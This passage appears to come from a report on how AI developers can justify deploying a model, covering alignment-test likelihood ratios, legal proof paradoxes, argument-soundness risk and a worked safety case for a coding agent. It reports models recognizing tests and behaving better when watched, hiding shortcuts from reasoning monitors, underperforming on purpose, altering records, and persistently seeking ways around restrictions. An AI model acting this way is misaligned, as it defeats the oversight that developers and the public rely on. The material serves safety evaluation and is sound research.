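Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the tests are independent, meaning that misaligned models that pass one test are no more likely than other misaligned models to pass the next. Test recognition breaks this assumption, because a model that recognizes one test will probably recognize similar ones.

Suppose half of misaligned models would recognize every test and behave well throughout, while the other half would pass each test 20 percent of the time. Then 60 percent of misaligned models would pass one test, 52 percent would pass two, and 50.4 percent would pass three. The share never falls below 50 percent, so no number of passes can favor alignment by more than 2 to 1. Because aligned models occasionally fail too, the ratio peaks at 1.93, after three tests. A developer who wrongly assumed the tests were independent would put the chance of misalignment after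 three passes at 0.09 percent. The correct figure is about 5.5 percent, some 60 times higher.

If a fraction *r* of misaligned models would pass every test, the ratio cannot exceed 1/*r*. To reach 111, the developer has to show that fewer than 1 in 111 misaligned models would pass them all. Doubts about the tests, or about whether the whole argument is sound, limit the ratio in the same way. For example, someone who is 95 percent sure that a misaligned version of the model couldn't recognize the tests can't claim a ratio above 20.

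Only evidence with a different weakness can raise the ceiling. After three passes, a fourth test of the same kind adds nothing. But suppose the developer also audits the model's internals, and that 95 percent of aligned models would pass the audit but only 30 percent of the test-recognizing models would. A pass would roughly triple the ratio, to about 6, and lower the chance of misalignment to 1.8 percent. That is still 18 times the limit, but no number of further behavioral tests could lower it as much.

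The developer also has to justify its estimate of the share of misaligned models that pass the tests. Nobody has a large sample of models that became misaligned by accident, so researchers train models with hidden flaws and count how many pass. If the tests catch all of 20 such models, the share that would pass could be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence, and the developer can defend a ratio of only about 7. To defend a ratio of 111, the tests would have to catch all of about 330 models. The planted flaws would also have to resemble the ones that training produces by accident, which is harder to check.

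### What a clean record can establish

Even if a model behaves the same in tests as in deployment, a clean record only puts an upper bound on its failure rate. If the model misbehaves at random in a fraction *p* of tasks, the chance of no misbehavior in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians use 3/*n* as the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure. A thousand clean trials support a claim that the rate is below 3 in 1,000. Supporting a claim that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials, or 6.9 million at 99.9 percent confidence.

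A limit of one misbehavior per million tasks may not be strict enough. A model that handles 10 million tasks a day could misbehave ten times a day at that rate.

The trials must also be a representative sample of the situations the model will encounter in use. Nobody can list those situations for a general-purpose model, because the range of possible inputs and outputs is, as Navaie puts it, effectively unbounded.

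The bound is on how often a model misbehaves, which is different from the probability that it is misaligned. A model that behaves well until it gets one particular opportunity has no steady failure rate to measure. Three million clean trials without that opportunity provide almost no evidence about how the model would act if the opportunity arose.

Software engineers reached similar conclusions about aircraft and reactor controls. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered an assessor who starts with no strong opinion about a program's failure rate. After the program has run for some time without failing, this assessor should give it only about an even chance of running for as long again. To be confident of the billion hours in the aviation standard after a thousand hours without failure, the assessor would have to be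 nearly certain before the test, and the test would add very little. Littlewood and Strigini also found other grounds for confidence, such as a careful development process and experience with similar systems, too weak to fill the gap.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached the same conclusion about testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also examined a popular workaround, in which separate teams write versions of a program and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. If the versions failed independently, engineers could multiply their failure rates to get a very low joint failure rate. But in experiments, separately written programs tended to fail on the same inputs more often than independence would predict. No feasible experiment could confirm independence at such low rates, because joint failures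 would be too rare to count. An AI developer who multiplies the ratios from several tests also assumes independence and has the same trouble confirming it.

### Whether tests are losing force as models improve

Models are getting better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to identify which transcripts were tests, using a pool of 413 tests and 333 real interactions. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real interaction, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

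These scores probably overstate what models notice unprompted, because the researchers asked the models directly. The scores could also be too low if some models hid what they knew. They measure an ability that a model might not use.

Models seem to recognize tests more often as ordinary training proceeds. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* mentions that a model talked more about being in alignment tests over the course of reinforcement learning aimed at capability. According to Anthropic's figures, cited by Li and colleagues, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 openly noted that it was in a test rose from 20 to 80 percent over its training.

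Sonnet 4.5 is also good evidence that recognizing a test can change a model's results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports that the model's rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests dropped unexpectedly to zero. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal signal associated with being tested, the rate was roughly 8 percent. Suppose a model that misbehaves in 8 percent of such scenarios goes through 50 of them. If it can't tell that they are tests, it has only a 1.5 percent chance of a clean record, so a clean record would favor alignment by about 65 to 1. But the record would be no evidence of alignment if the model recognized every scenario as a test.

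Other studies suggest that recognition often makes less difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behavior changes little when they say they are being tested, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. A high recognition score is therefore not enough to show that 90 percent of misaligned models would pass. The developer has to measure the effect in its own model, for example by repeating the tests with the internal signal suppressed.

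*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside organization declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested. In effect, the organization judged that its test results had a likelihood ratio near 1, which would leave the developer about as confident in the model's alignment as it was before the tests.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave because it has noticed that nothing in a simulation has consequences. A developer may explain away a failure this way, but needs evidence for the explanation, such as better behavior when the signal is suppressed.

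More realistic tests would help, and some researchers build them from real conversations by deleting the ending and having the new model write another. But Li and colleagues found that even after they replaced a conversation's last nine messages, the original model's style still affected how test-like the conversation looked.

#### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Dragan and Popa describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached this reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, but solution features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent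 more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a similar run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

The run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures may not carry over to other models. But anyone judging it by the written reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behavior got worse.

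The change also makes a clean log weaker evidence that a model took no shortcuts. Suppose monitors catch every shortcut that a model mentions and none that it doesn't. A model that took three shortcuts would have escaped notice about 1 time in 700 at the start of the run and about 1 time in 21 at the end. A reviewer who kept using the earlier figure would overstate the strength of this evidence more than thirtyfold.

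Written reasoning may become less informative even if nobody penalizes it. Lindsey (2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*) says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Some models can also control what they write. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is still better at this than any current model, and that the benchmark that revealed this did not exist when the model came out.

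#### Training that resembles the test

Developers can also make a test less informative by training a model on cases like it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used tests that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that resisted the temptation. Responses that only showed good behavior lowered the rate of misaligned behavior on the tests from 22 to 15 percent. Responses that also discussed the ethics of the situation lowered it to about 3 percent, and a larger set of them to about 1 percent. But training on these dilemmas did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call the approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

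The researchers did better with a different method, training the model on conversations in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. This worked as well on the original tests with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model did best on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The stories were not about blackmail, so the model had not simply learned the right answer to the test.

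Two models with the same score can deserve different amounts of confidence. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. A reviewer who sees a low failure rate should ask what the developer trained on and look for results from tests that did not influence the training.

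It is still unclear how often alignment training carries over to new situations. In December, Lindsey wrote that it "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The methods that worked for Kutasov and colleagues may therefore be exceptions, and most of their experiments used older, less capable models. After Anthropic had made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, researchers tested agents in a wider range of simulated workplaces. In a follow-up study on the company's alignment blog, they reported finding agents that altered records, hid a code change and mislabeled a transcript.

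### Evidence that relies less on behavior in tests

As the stakes rise, a developer needs stronger evidence of alignment, but each test may provide less of it. If the stakes ratio in the worked case grows tenfold and the share of misaligned models that pass each test rises from 20 to 90 percent, the developer would need 74 independent passes instead of three. It would also have less reason to assume the passes are independent, because a model's ability to recognize tests could explain all of them at once, so it needs other kinds of evidence.

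Proof that a model can't do the harm is the evidence least weakened by the model recognizing a test, because a model without the ability gains nothing from recognizing it. The main danger is that the model might underperform on purpose. Researchers have trained a 14-billion-parameter model to resist further training meant to bring out its knowledge of dangerous biology. The resistance sometimes failed, and the model's written reasoning revealed the strategy, so the result is more a reason to treat such evidence carefully than to discard it. The more serious limit is that inability becomes harder to prove as models improve.

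Evidence from a model's internals can reveal problems that don't show in its behavior, as it did with Sonnet 4.5. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes how Hua and colleagues (2025) checked the method on a model they had trained to act differently when it recognized a test. They adjusted the model's internal activity, and it then behaved in tests as it did with real users. In Sonnet 4.5, though, the adjustment only partly removed the problem, so the 8 percent figure is not a firm estimate of how the model behaves in real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a warning that an apparent signal of test recognition may instead reflect the format of the prompt. Outside evaluators often can't use these methods because they lack access to the model's internals.

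Records of monitored use avoid the problem of artificial scenarios, although a model may still know that people are watching. But dangerous opportunities may be rare. Suppose a misaligned model would sabotage its work only in circumstances that arise once in 100,000 tasks. Ten thousand clean tasks would favor alignment by only about 1.1 to 1, no more than one pass on the weak test. A million clean tasks would favor it by about 22,000 to 1 if the monitors would notice every attempt. If there is a 10 percent chance that the monitors can't detect this kind of sabotage at all, the ratio can't exceed 10 to 1.

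A model's track record also covers only the access it has had. A model that would misbehave only when it expected to succeed could summarize documents for months without incident, then behave differently once it could edit its successor's training code. Before granting that access, the developer can start collecting evidence about the new job by letting the model propose changes that people check before they run.

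## Why a low probability may not be enough

Suppose a developer combines all its test results and estimates a 0.05 percent chance of harmful misalignment, half of what it can tolerate. Under Kaplan's rule, it should deploy. Critics of the rule would first ask how the developer reached that estimate. Some legal theorists argue that a favorable probability can be a bad basis for a decision if it comes from the wrong kind of evidence. Some philosophers and engineers add that very low estimates are often lower than anyone could justify.

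### The gatecrasher and the blue bus

Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, imagined a rodeo where 1,000 people are in the seats but only 499 paid. The organizers issued no tickets, and nobody can say whether a particular spectator paid or climbed over the fence. If the organizers sue one spectator for the price of admission, they should win under the ordinary civil standard, because the probability that he did not pay is 0.501. Cohen thought it absurdly unjust that they could then sue everyone else on the same evidence and collect 1,000 fees, while admitting that 499 people had already paid.

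Courts have resisted such evidence in real cases. Martin Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, describes a Massachusetts driver who swerved into a parked car in 1941 to avoid an oncoming bus. The bus did not stop and there were no other witnesses, but only one company ran a bus line on that street. The driver sued the company and lost. The state's highest court accepted that the "mathematical chances" might favor her somewhat, but held that this was not enough.

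Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare two cases. In one, a witness who is right about 70 percent of the time says that a bus from the Blue Bus Company caused an accident. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70 percent of the buses in the area. A court would normally accept the testimony but reject the market share, even though the chance of a mistake is 30 percent in both cases. Legal theorists call cases like these proof paradoxes.

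Cohen blamed the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to one. Under that rule, if there is little evidence that a spectator paid, the case that he didn't is automatically stronger. Cohen wanted a measure of proof that allowed both sides to have weak cases. Thin evidence about an AI model may likewise make only a weak case for either alignment or misalignment.

Probabilists, who think that standards of proof are probability thresholds, can accept the verdict against the spectator. If the court held all 1,000 people liable, it would make 499 mistakes, and if it cleared them all, it would make 501. The gap is much wider in a version that Enoch and colleagues discuss, where only ten of the 1,000 people bought tickets. Holding everyone liable would then produce ten mistakes, and clearing everyone would produce 990.

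The legal scholar David Kaye gave another probabilist reply. He argued that 0.501 is the wrong probability, because organizers who could have looked for a witness, photograph or receipt but bring none give the court a reason to doubt their case. Similarly, a reviewer should wonder why a developer that could have tested its new model offers only the good record of its earlier ones.

### What bare statistics lack

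The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that evidence against an individual needs a causal link to the fact in dispute. If the witness saw the accident, the blue bus helped cause the testimony. The company's market share has no such connection to this accident.

Enoch and colleagues reject the causal theory of knowledge that Thomson relied on and propose a test they call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. They compare two lottery tickets. One has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and its owner has not heard the result. The other had a better chance, but its owner has seen different winning numbers in a newspaper, and the possibility of a misprint leaves a one-in-a-million chance that it won. Most people would say that only the newspaper reader knows the ticket lost. If that ticket had won, the newspaper would probably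 have printed its number, and the owner would not believe it had lost. The first owner has only the odds to go on, and those would be the same even if the ticket had won.

Smith's explanation is that if the witness is wrong about the bus, something must account for the mistake, such as a lie, a hallucination or a bus carrying another company's logo. If the court relies on market share and gets the wrong company, the mistake needs no such explanation, because everyone knew that some of the buses belonged to other companies.

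Enoch and colleagues explain why bare statistics fall short of knowledge, but they deny that courts should care about knowledge for its own sake. They ask whether parents would choose for their children a criminal justice system that convicts only on sensitive evidence or one that convicts fewer innocent people. Choosing the first seems like a fetish to them. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, a later paper by members of the same group, again argues that explaining the intuition does not by itself justify the legal rule.

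Enoch and Spectre justify their sensitivity test in terms of incentives. A rodeo spectator knows that the attendance figures will look the same whether or not he pays, so a court that relied on those figures would give him no reason to pay. Michael Pardo prefers a different test, safety, which asks roughly whether the belief could easily have been false. Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their account against his criticisms in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*.

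### The same tests applied to a model

The good record of a developer's earlier models is like the bus company's market share, because it would be the same even if the new model were misaligned. The table applies the three explanations to this record and to evidence about the new model itself.

| Evidence | Causal link to this model's tendencies | Would it probably differ if this model were misaligned? | Would a mistake call for an explanation? |
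|---|---|---|---|
| Good record of earlier models | Indirect, through shared methods | No | Not much, since some models may simply differ |
| Records of this model's training | Yes, training produces the tendencies | Only if the records capture what went wrong | Yes |
| Behavioral tests the model can recognize | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes |
| Audit of this model's internals | Yes | Yes, if the method can detect the problem | Yes |

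Even evidence about the right model can therefore be insensitive. A developer could follow the same training recipe twice and get an aligned model and a misaligned one, with records that look alike.

A probabilist can express most of this by giving insensitive evidence a likelihood ratio close to 1. But a developer who starts from a very low estimate could still reach a probability of 0.05 percent without any informative evidence about the new model.

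The record of earlier models can't justify such a low starting point. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next model goes wrong after *n* good ones as 1/(*n* + 2). After 20 good models, that is about 4.5 percent, and a developer would need 998 to reach 0.1 percent. The formula also assumes that the next model is like the others, but a more capable model may be the first that could do serious harm. In that case, the good record partly reflects what the earlier models were unable to do.

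The legal analogy is weakest on fairness. A court that relies on bare statistics may wrong a spectator who paid, but a release decision has no defendant. It spreads a risk over the public, whose main interest is in how often such decisions go wrong. Doctors and insurers routinely rely on statistics for such decisions, and Enoch and colleagues accept that statistics can justify actions such as avoiding sandwiches from a deli with a bad record. So fairness is no reason to ignore how earlier models turned out. If two of a company's last ten models had been misaligned, a reviewer could hold the next one back until there was better evidence about it without doing anyone an injustice like the spectator's.

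The argument about incentives does carry over. If a good record were enough to clear the next model, the decision would not depend on how carefully the developer had trained and tested that model. A company could train and test several generations less carefully, and its record would still look good until something went wrong. The record should therefore help set the starting probability, but a developer should always have to add evidence that would probably have looked different if the new model were misaligned.

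### What a single number leaves out

The legal scholar Laurence Tribe warned in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) that jurors shown an impressive number would give too little weight to doubts that nobody could quantify. In *People v. Collins* (1968), a California prosecutor multiplied assumed frequencies for a yellow car, a blond ponytail, a beard and other features, and told the jury that only one couple in 12 million would match the description of two robbers. The figure did not account for the chance that the witnesses were mistaken or that the robbers wore disguises. In a deployment review, a pass rate of 99.8 percent could similarly lead reviewers to give too little weight to a researcher's unease about three odd transcripts.

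Verbal assessments can mislead as well as numerical ones, and *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example of each. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood different things by the assessment that it had a "fair chance" of success. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about how seals would perform in the cold. A developer can guard against both mistakes by reporting its probability with a list of the doubts that the calculation omits.

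#### Rival explanations

Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue that courts don't really use probability thresholds. *Decision Theory, Relative Plausibility and the Criminal Standard of Proof* (Biedermann, Caruso and Kotsoglou) describes their account, in which a civil court asks which side better explains the evidence, and a criminal court convicts only if there is a plausible explanation on which the defendant is guilty and no plausible explanation on which the defendant is innocent. Allen (2018) adds, in *The Declining Utility of Analyzing Burdens of Persuasion*, that nobody can assign a probability to an explanation without knowing the competing explanations.

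The criminal standard of proof suggests listing the possible explanations when a model passes all its alignment tests. The model may be aligned. It may also have recognized the tests or lacked the skill to misbehave successfully, the developer may have trained it on similar cases, or the tests may not have included an opportunity it would act on. The developer should have to say what evidence counts against each explanation other than alignment. An overall probability can hide the fact that nobody considered one of them.

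Dale Nance, another legal scholar, objects that calling a rival explanation "plausible" doesn't settle how strong a doubt must be before it counts. Allen replies that people can judge one explanation much more plausible than another without using numbers, and that critics such as Nance don't define the higher standards of proof numerically either. Biedermann and colleagues think the two approaches are compatible, because deciding that an explanation is plausible enough to matter is itself a decision whose errors have consequences. That seems right for AI. If the tolerable probability is 0.1 percent, a rival explanation with a 1 percent chance of being true may be reason enough not to deploy, though few people would ordinarily call it plausible.

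#### Missing evidence

Nance's *The Burdens of Proof* (2016) distinguishes how strongly the evidence favors one side from how complete the evidence is. It builds on Keynes's idea that evidence has weight, which can grow even if the probability stays the same. Two reviewers could each put the chance of misalignment at 0.08 percent, but one who spent months with the model, its training data and its internals would have much less left to discover than one who spent a day with the test scores.

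Probabilists can reply that completeness matters only because further evidence might change the decision, and that decision theory can already calculate what such evidence is worth. Suppose deploying an aligned model is worth $1 billion and deploying a misaligned one would lose $999 billion, so the highest tolerable probability of misalignment is 0.1 percent. If the probability is 0.08 percent, deploying has an expected value of $200 million. Suppose the developer could first run an audit that 95 percent of aligned models and 30 percent of misaligned ones would pass. If the model failed, the probability of misalignment would rise to about 1.1 percent, and the developer would not deploy it. The audit would raise the expected value to about $710 million, so it is worth about $510 million before subtracting its cost and the cost of the delay.

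The developer met the probability limit before the audit, but skipping the audit would still have been foolish. A full calculation would in principle show this without a separate requirement that the evidence be complete. However, the developer supplies the numbers, and an outsider can more easily check whether it ran an available audit than whether those numbers are right.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

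A safety case might conclude that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is really the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The overall probability is

*P*(catastrophe) = *P*(catastrophe if sound) × *P*(sound) + *P*(catastrophe if unsound) × *P*(unsound)

Suppose a safety case puts the risk at about 1 in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the case is unsound, and the risk would then be 1 percent. The possibility of a flaw raises the total risk to about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the stated figure. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly help, because nearly all the risk comes from that possibility.

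Assuming a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues divide the possible errors into bad theories, bad models and bad calculations. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

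Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. Physicists had estimated a chance of less than 2 in a billion per year that a collider in New York would produce a kind of matter capable of consuming the Earth. The argument took about 30 steps. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of a flaw somewhere, which is more than a million times the estimate. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed that the argument treated humanity's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been left to observe a disaster. Their corrected estimate was even lower, but the original experts had missed the error.

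*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) considers how the same problem affects courts. It reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup> that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole. A judge who can't check the physics can still consider how often experts make mistakes, which is far more often than once in 10<sup>40</sup> cases.

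Doubt about an argument could in principle also lower a risk estimate, but an estimate near zero has little room to fall, as Page noted of small probabilities. A more worrying objection is that every argument might be flawed, so nobody could show that anything is safe enough. Ord and colleagues answer that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that both fail. The Large Hadron Collider's safety analysis had three layers: black holes should evaporate; if they didn't, they should be unable to shed their electric charge; and if they could shed it, they should have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

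Suppose two arguments about an AI model each have a 1 percent chance of being unsound. If they are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in 10,000, and the total risk in the example falls to about 2 in a million. If one being unsound makes it 50 percent likely that the other is too, the total risk is about 1 in 20,000. Two arguments could be linked in this way if both assume the model is unaware of the tests.

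The developer can also reduce the harm an unsound case would lead to, for example by limiting what the model can access. This is often more practical at very high stakes. If the tolerable probability of harm is 1 in 8 million, and the probability of harm given an unsound case is 1 percent, the chance that the case is unsound has to be below 1 in 80,000. That figure would be hard to justify for a single argument about a new kind of system.

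### Numbers for whole safety cases

Researchers have tried to calculate confidence in a safety case from confidence in its parts. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this on a small part of a case about cyberattacks. The claim was that a company would detect a new kind of attack that used its AI system and take the system offline within seven days. This claim depended on seven components, such as evidence that an emergency procedure works and an assumption that the test of that procedure was realistic.

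If the components are independent and all of them are necessary, their probabilities multiply. To have 95 percent confidence in the claim, a reviewer needs about 99.3 percent confidence in each component. A more cautious method, which adds up each component's probability of being false, gives nearly the same answer. On the same assumptions, a case with 100 components would need about 99.95 percent confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach even 99.3 percent for a component that depends on uncertain future events.

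These methods also penalize thoroughness, because each assumption a developer states adds another factor below 1. Leaving an assumption out makes the developer appear more certain. Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed both methods, no longer recommend them for general use. Their newer method distinguishes components that are all necessary from components that support the same claim in different ways, so a second line of evidence can raise confidence.

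In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, written for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 techniques and found that nine could give implausible results. The published examples for the other three gave them no suitable starting point for their analysis. To test one technique, they supposed that a system had 21 hazards and that the evidence about one of them was bad. The calculated support for safety was 0.765, which counted as acceptable. When they relabeled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, support fell to 0.079, although the system and the evidence were the same.

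With another technique, cutting confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9 percent to 0.1 percent lowered confidence that the system was safe only from 90 to 86 percent. A reviewer who looked only at the final figure would see little sign that the list was almost certainly incomplete.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their approach would reject such a case before any calculation, because nobody could accept that the list was complete. If the calculation were done anyway, it would give a confidence close to zero. This answers the counterexample, but it relies mainly on human reviewers to notice the gap. It also doesn't meet Graydon and Holloway's broader demand for evidence that a technique gives trustworthy results when ordinary analysts use it. Practitioners seem to have doubts too. Of 19 whose interviews Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 had negative views of quantitative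 methods and one had a positive view.

The numbers are still useful for comparing two versions of a case or finding its weakest part. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate them only after reviewers have dealt with the defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or the step that leads to it. Barrett and colleagues follow the same order. However high the calculated confidence, they treat a claim with an uninvestigated defeater as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it.

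### A rule for using the probability

The criticisms are good reasons not to let a probability decide alone, but they don't justify ignoring it. A case can be thorough and have no known flaw while still leaving a 5 percent chance of misalignment, which is far too high if the loss would be 1,000 times the benefit. A developer should therefore have to meet three requirements before deploying:

1. The probability of harmful misalignment is below the tolerable limit, after adding the risk that the argument itself is unsound.
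2. The evidence is complete enough. The developer has run every available test that could change the decision and is worth its cost, including some that would probably have come out differently if this model were misaligned. It has explained in writing why it skipped any others.
3. No defeater remains unanswered. An answer needs evidence, and a low estimate of the chance that the defeater is true is not enough.

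The third requirement could block any deployment if every vague worry counted as a defeater. Anyone raising a defeater should identify the claim it affects and explain how that claim could be false. The developer could also leave a defeater unresolved if the case would still meet the limit with the defeater assumed true. For example, doubts about one of five monitoring systems need not stop a deployment if the other four would be enough.

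A perfectly calculated probability would already account for missing evidence and unanswered doubts, as probabilists may point out, but nobody has one for an AI model. The extra requirements will sometimes delay a model that a perfect calculation would have cleared, but outsiders can check whether a model meets them without agreeing on a probability.

The developer described earlier estimated a risk of 0.05 percent against a limit of 0.1 percent. If there is a 1 percent chance that its safety case is unsound, and the risk in that case would be 5 percent, the total risk is 0.0995 percent, which just meets the limit. At a 2 percent chance, the total is about 0.15 percent, which exceeds it. If a reviewer then discovers that the training data contained near-copies of the alignment tests, the developer has to test the model on situations unlike those in the training data and should delay deployment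 until it has the results. Raising the 0.05 percent estimate slightly would not be enough, because that estimate assumed that passing the original tests was informative.

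## Writing the safety argument and having it attacked

A reviewer can look for unanswered defeaters only if the developer has written down its whole argument, including the steps that seemed too obvious to mention. In high-risk industries, companies set out this argument in a safety case. Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and they spread to other industries as accidents discredited the older approach, in which companies mostly showed that a plant was safe by following design rules. That approach gave them little reason to look for dangers that the rules left out.

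### The four parts

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) proposes that AI developers write safety cases before major decisions, have someone else review them, and give them to whoever decides. Each case has four parts. The scope describes the system, who can use it and with what safeguards. The objectives define "safe enough". The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. The system counts as unsafe until the arguments are convincing, so the developer has the burden of proof.

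Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a chatbot. They treat the risk as unacceptable if, in any year, the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million or more. Their argument is that the model isn't capable enough to cause such harm. The case allows for some further training and for a year of improvement in the tools that people build around the model. Once the model goes beyond that, the case expires and the developer must write a new one. Buhl and colleagues don't claim that a case like this would be sound.

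A safety case has to show that a model is safe enough, not just that the developer followed its own policy. If the policy requires no extra safeguards for models below some capability threshold, the developer must explain why those models are safe enough without them.

There is little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, although most practitioners think they work. The better-supported reason to write one is that it lets other people see each step of the argument and attack it.

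### An example: a coding agent for internal use

Suppose a company wants its engineers to use a new coding agent, an AI system that plans, writes and tests changes to software by itself. The agent is skilled enough to hide a harmful change, so the company can't argue that the agent is safe because it is unable to cause harm.

The company starts by stating a specific claim and the use it covers. For example, it could claim that, over eight weeks of use by 200 engineers, the agent has less than a 0.1 percent chance of sabotaging the company's software in a way that causes serious harm. "The agent is aligned" would be too vague to check. During the eight weeks, the agent may edit a copy of any internal code, including the code that trains and tests other models. It has no internet access, and a person must approve each change before it takes effect.

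The next step is to break the claim into four sub-claims. To do serious harm, the agent would have to attempt sabotage and then either get a bad change past the reviewers or get around the limits on its access. Three sub-claims cover these steps, and the company also has to show a fourth, that there is no other route to serious harm.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| There are only two routes to serious harm | A hazard analysis by the engineers who run the systems | The agent could persuade an engineer to run a script that nobody has reviewed |
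| Reviewers and automated monitors would catch a sabotaged change | They caught 196 of 200 that a red team planted | The agent's sabotage might be subtler than the red team's |
| The agent can't get around its limits | Red-teamers tried for two weeks and failed | The agent might be more persistent |
| The agent is unlikely to attempt sabotage | Behavioral tests and an audit of its internals, from which the company estimates a 2 percent chance | The agent may have recognized the tests |

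The company also has to explain how each piece of evidence supports its sub-claim. With 4 misses in 200, the true miss rate could be as high as about 4.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If the chance of an attempt is 2 percent, the chance of a missed attempt is then 0.09 percent, which leaves almost no room for risk from the other route.

This calculation also assumes that the company stops the agent the first time it catches an attempt. If engineers mistook a bad change for an ordinary bug and let the agent carry on, 20 attempts would have about a 60 percent chance of getting at least one bad change through. The rule for stopping the agent is therefore part of the argument, and the company needs evidence that people would follow it, such as the results of a drill.

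Then the company tries to answer the defeaters. It blocks unreviewed scripts and checks that the block works. It has a copy of the agent write the sabotage for a second red-team exercise. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a precedent for the worry about persistence. It describes an internal model, built to work for long periods, that kept looking for ways around its restrictions where earlier models had given up. Tests before deployment had not captured this behavior. So the company also tells a copy of the agent to escape and lets it try for as long as a real working session would last.

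The company can't settle whether the agent recognized the tests. A reviewer argues that the chance of attempted sabotage could be 10 percent rather than 2, which would raise the combined chance to 0.45 percent, more than four times the limit. The company records this defeater as open and bars the agent from code that trains, tests or monitors models. This makes the agent less useful, but it can do far less harm. If the stakes ratio falls from 1,000 to 10, the tolerable probability rises to about 9 percent. Even an agent that was certain to attempt sabotage would have about a 4.5 percent chance of getting it past review, which is below the new limit, so the company can leave the defeater open. However, the new case relies more on the third sub-claim, because an agent that got around its limits could reach the forbidden code again.

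Finally, the company lists the findings that would void the case:

- Someone retrains the agent, gives it more access or lets it run for longer.
- Monitors record a confirmed attempt to get around a limit.
- In a monthly repeat of the planted-sabotage test, the reviewers miss more than 1 change in 20.
- The eight weeks end.

Someone has to be responsible for watching for each of these and have the authority to pause the agent. In its case, OpenAI paused access to the model, rebuilt the safeguards using what it had learned, and then restored limited access.

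### What safety engineers object to

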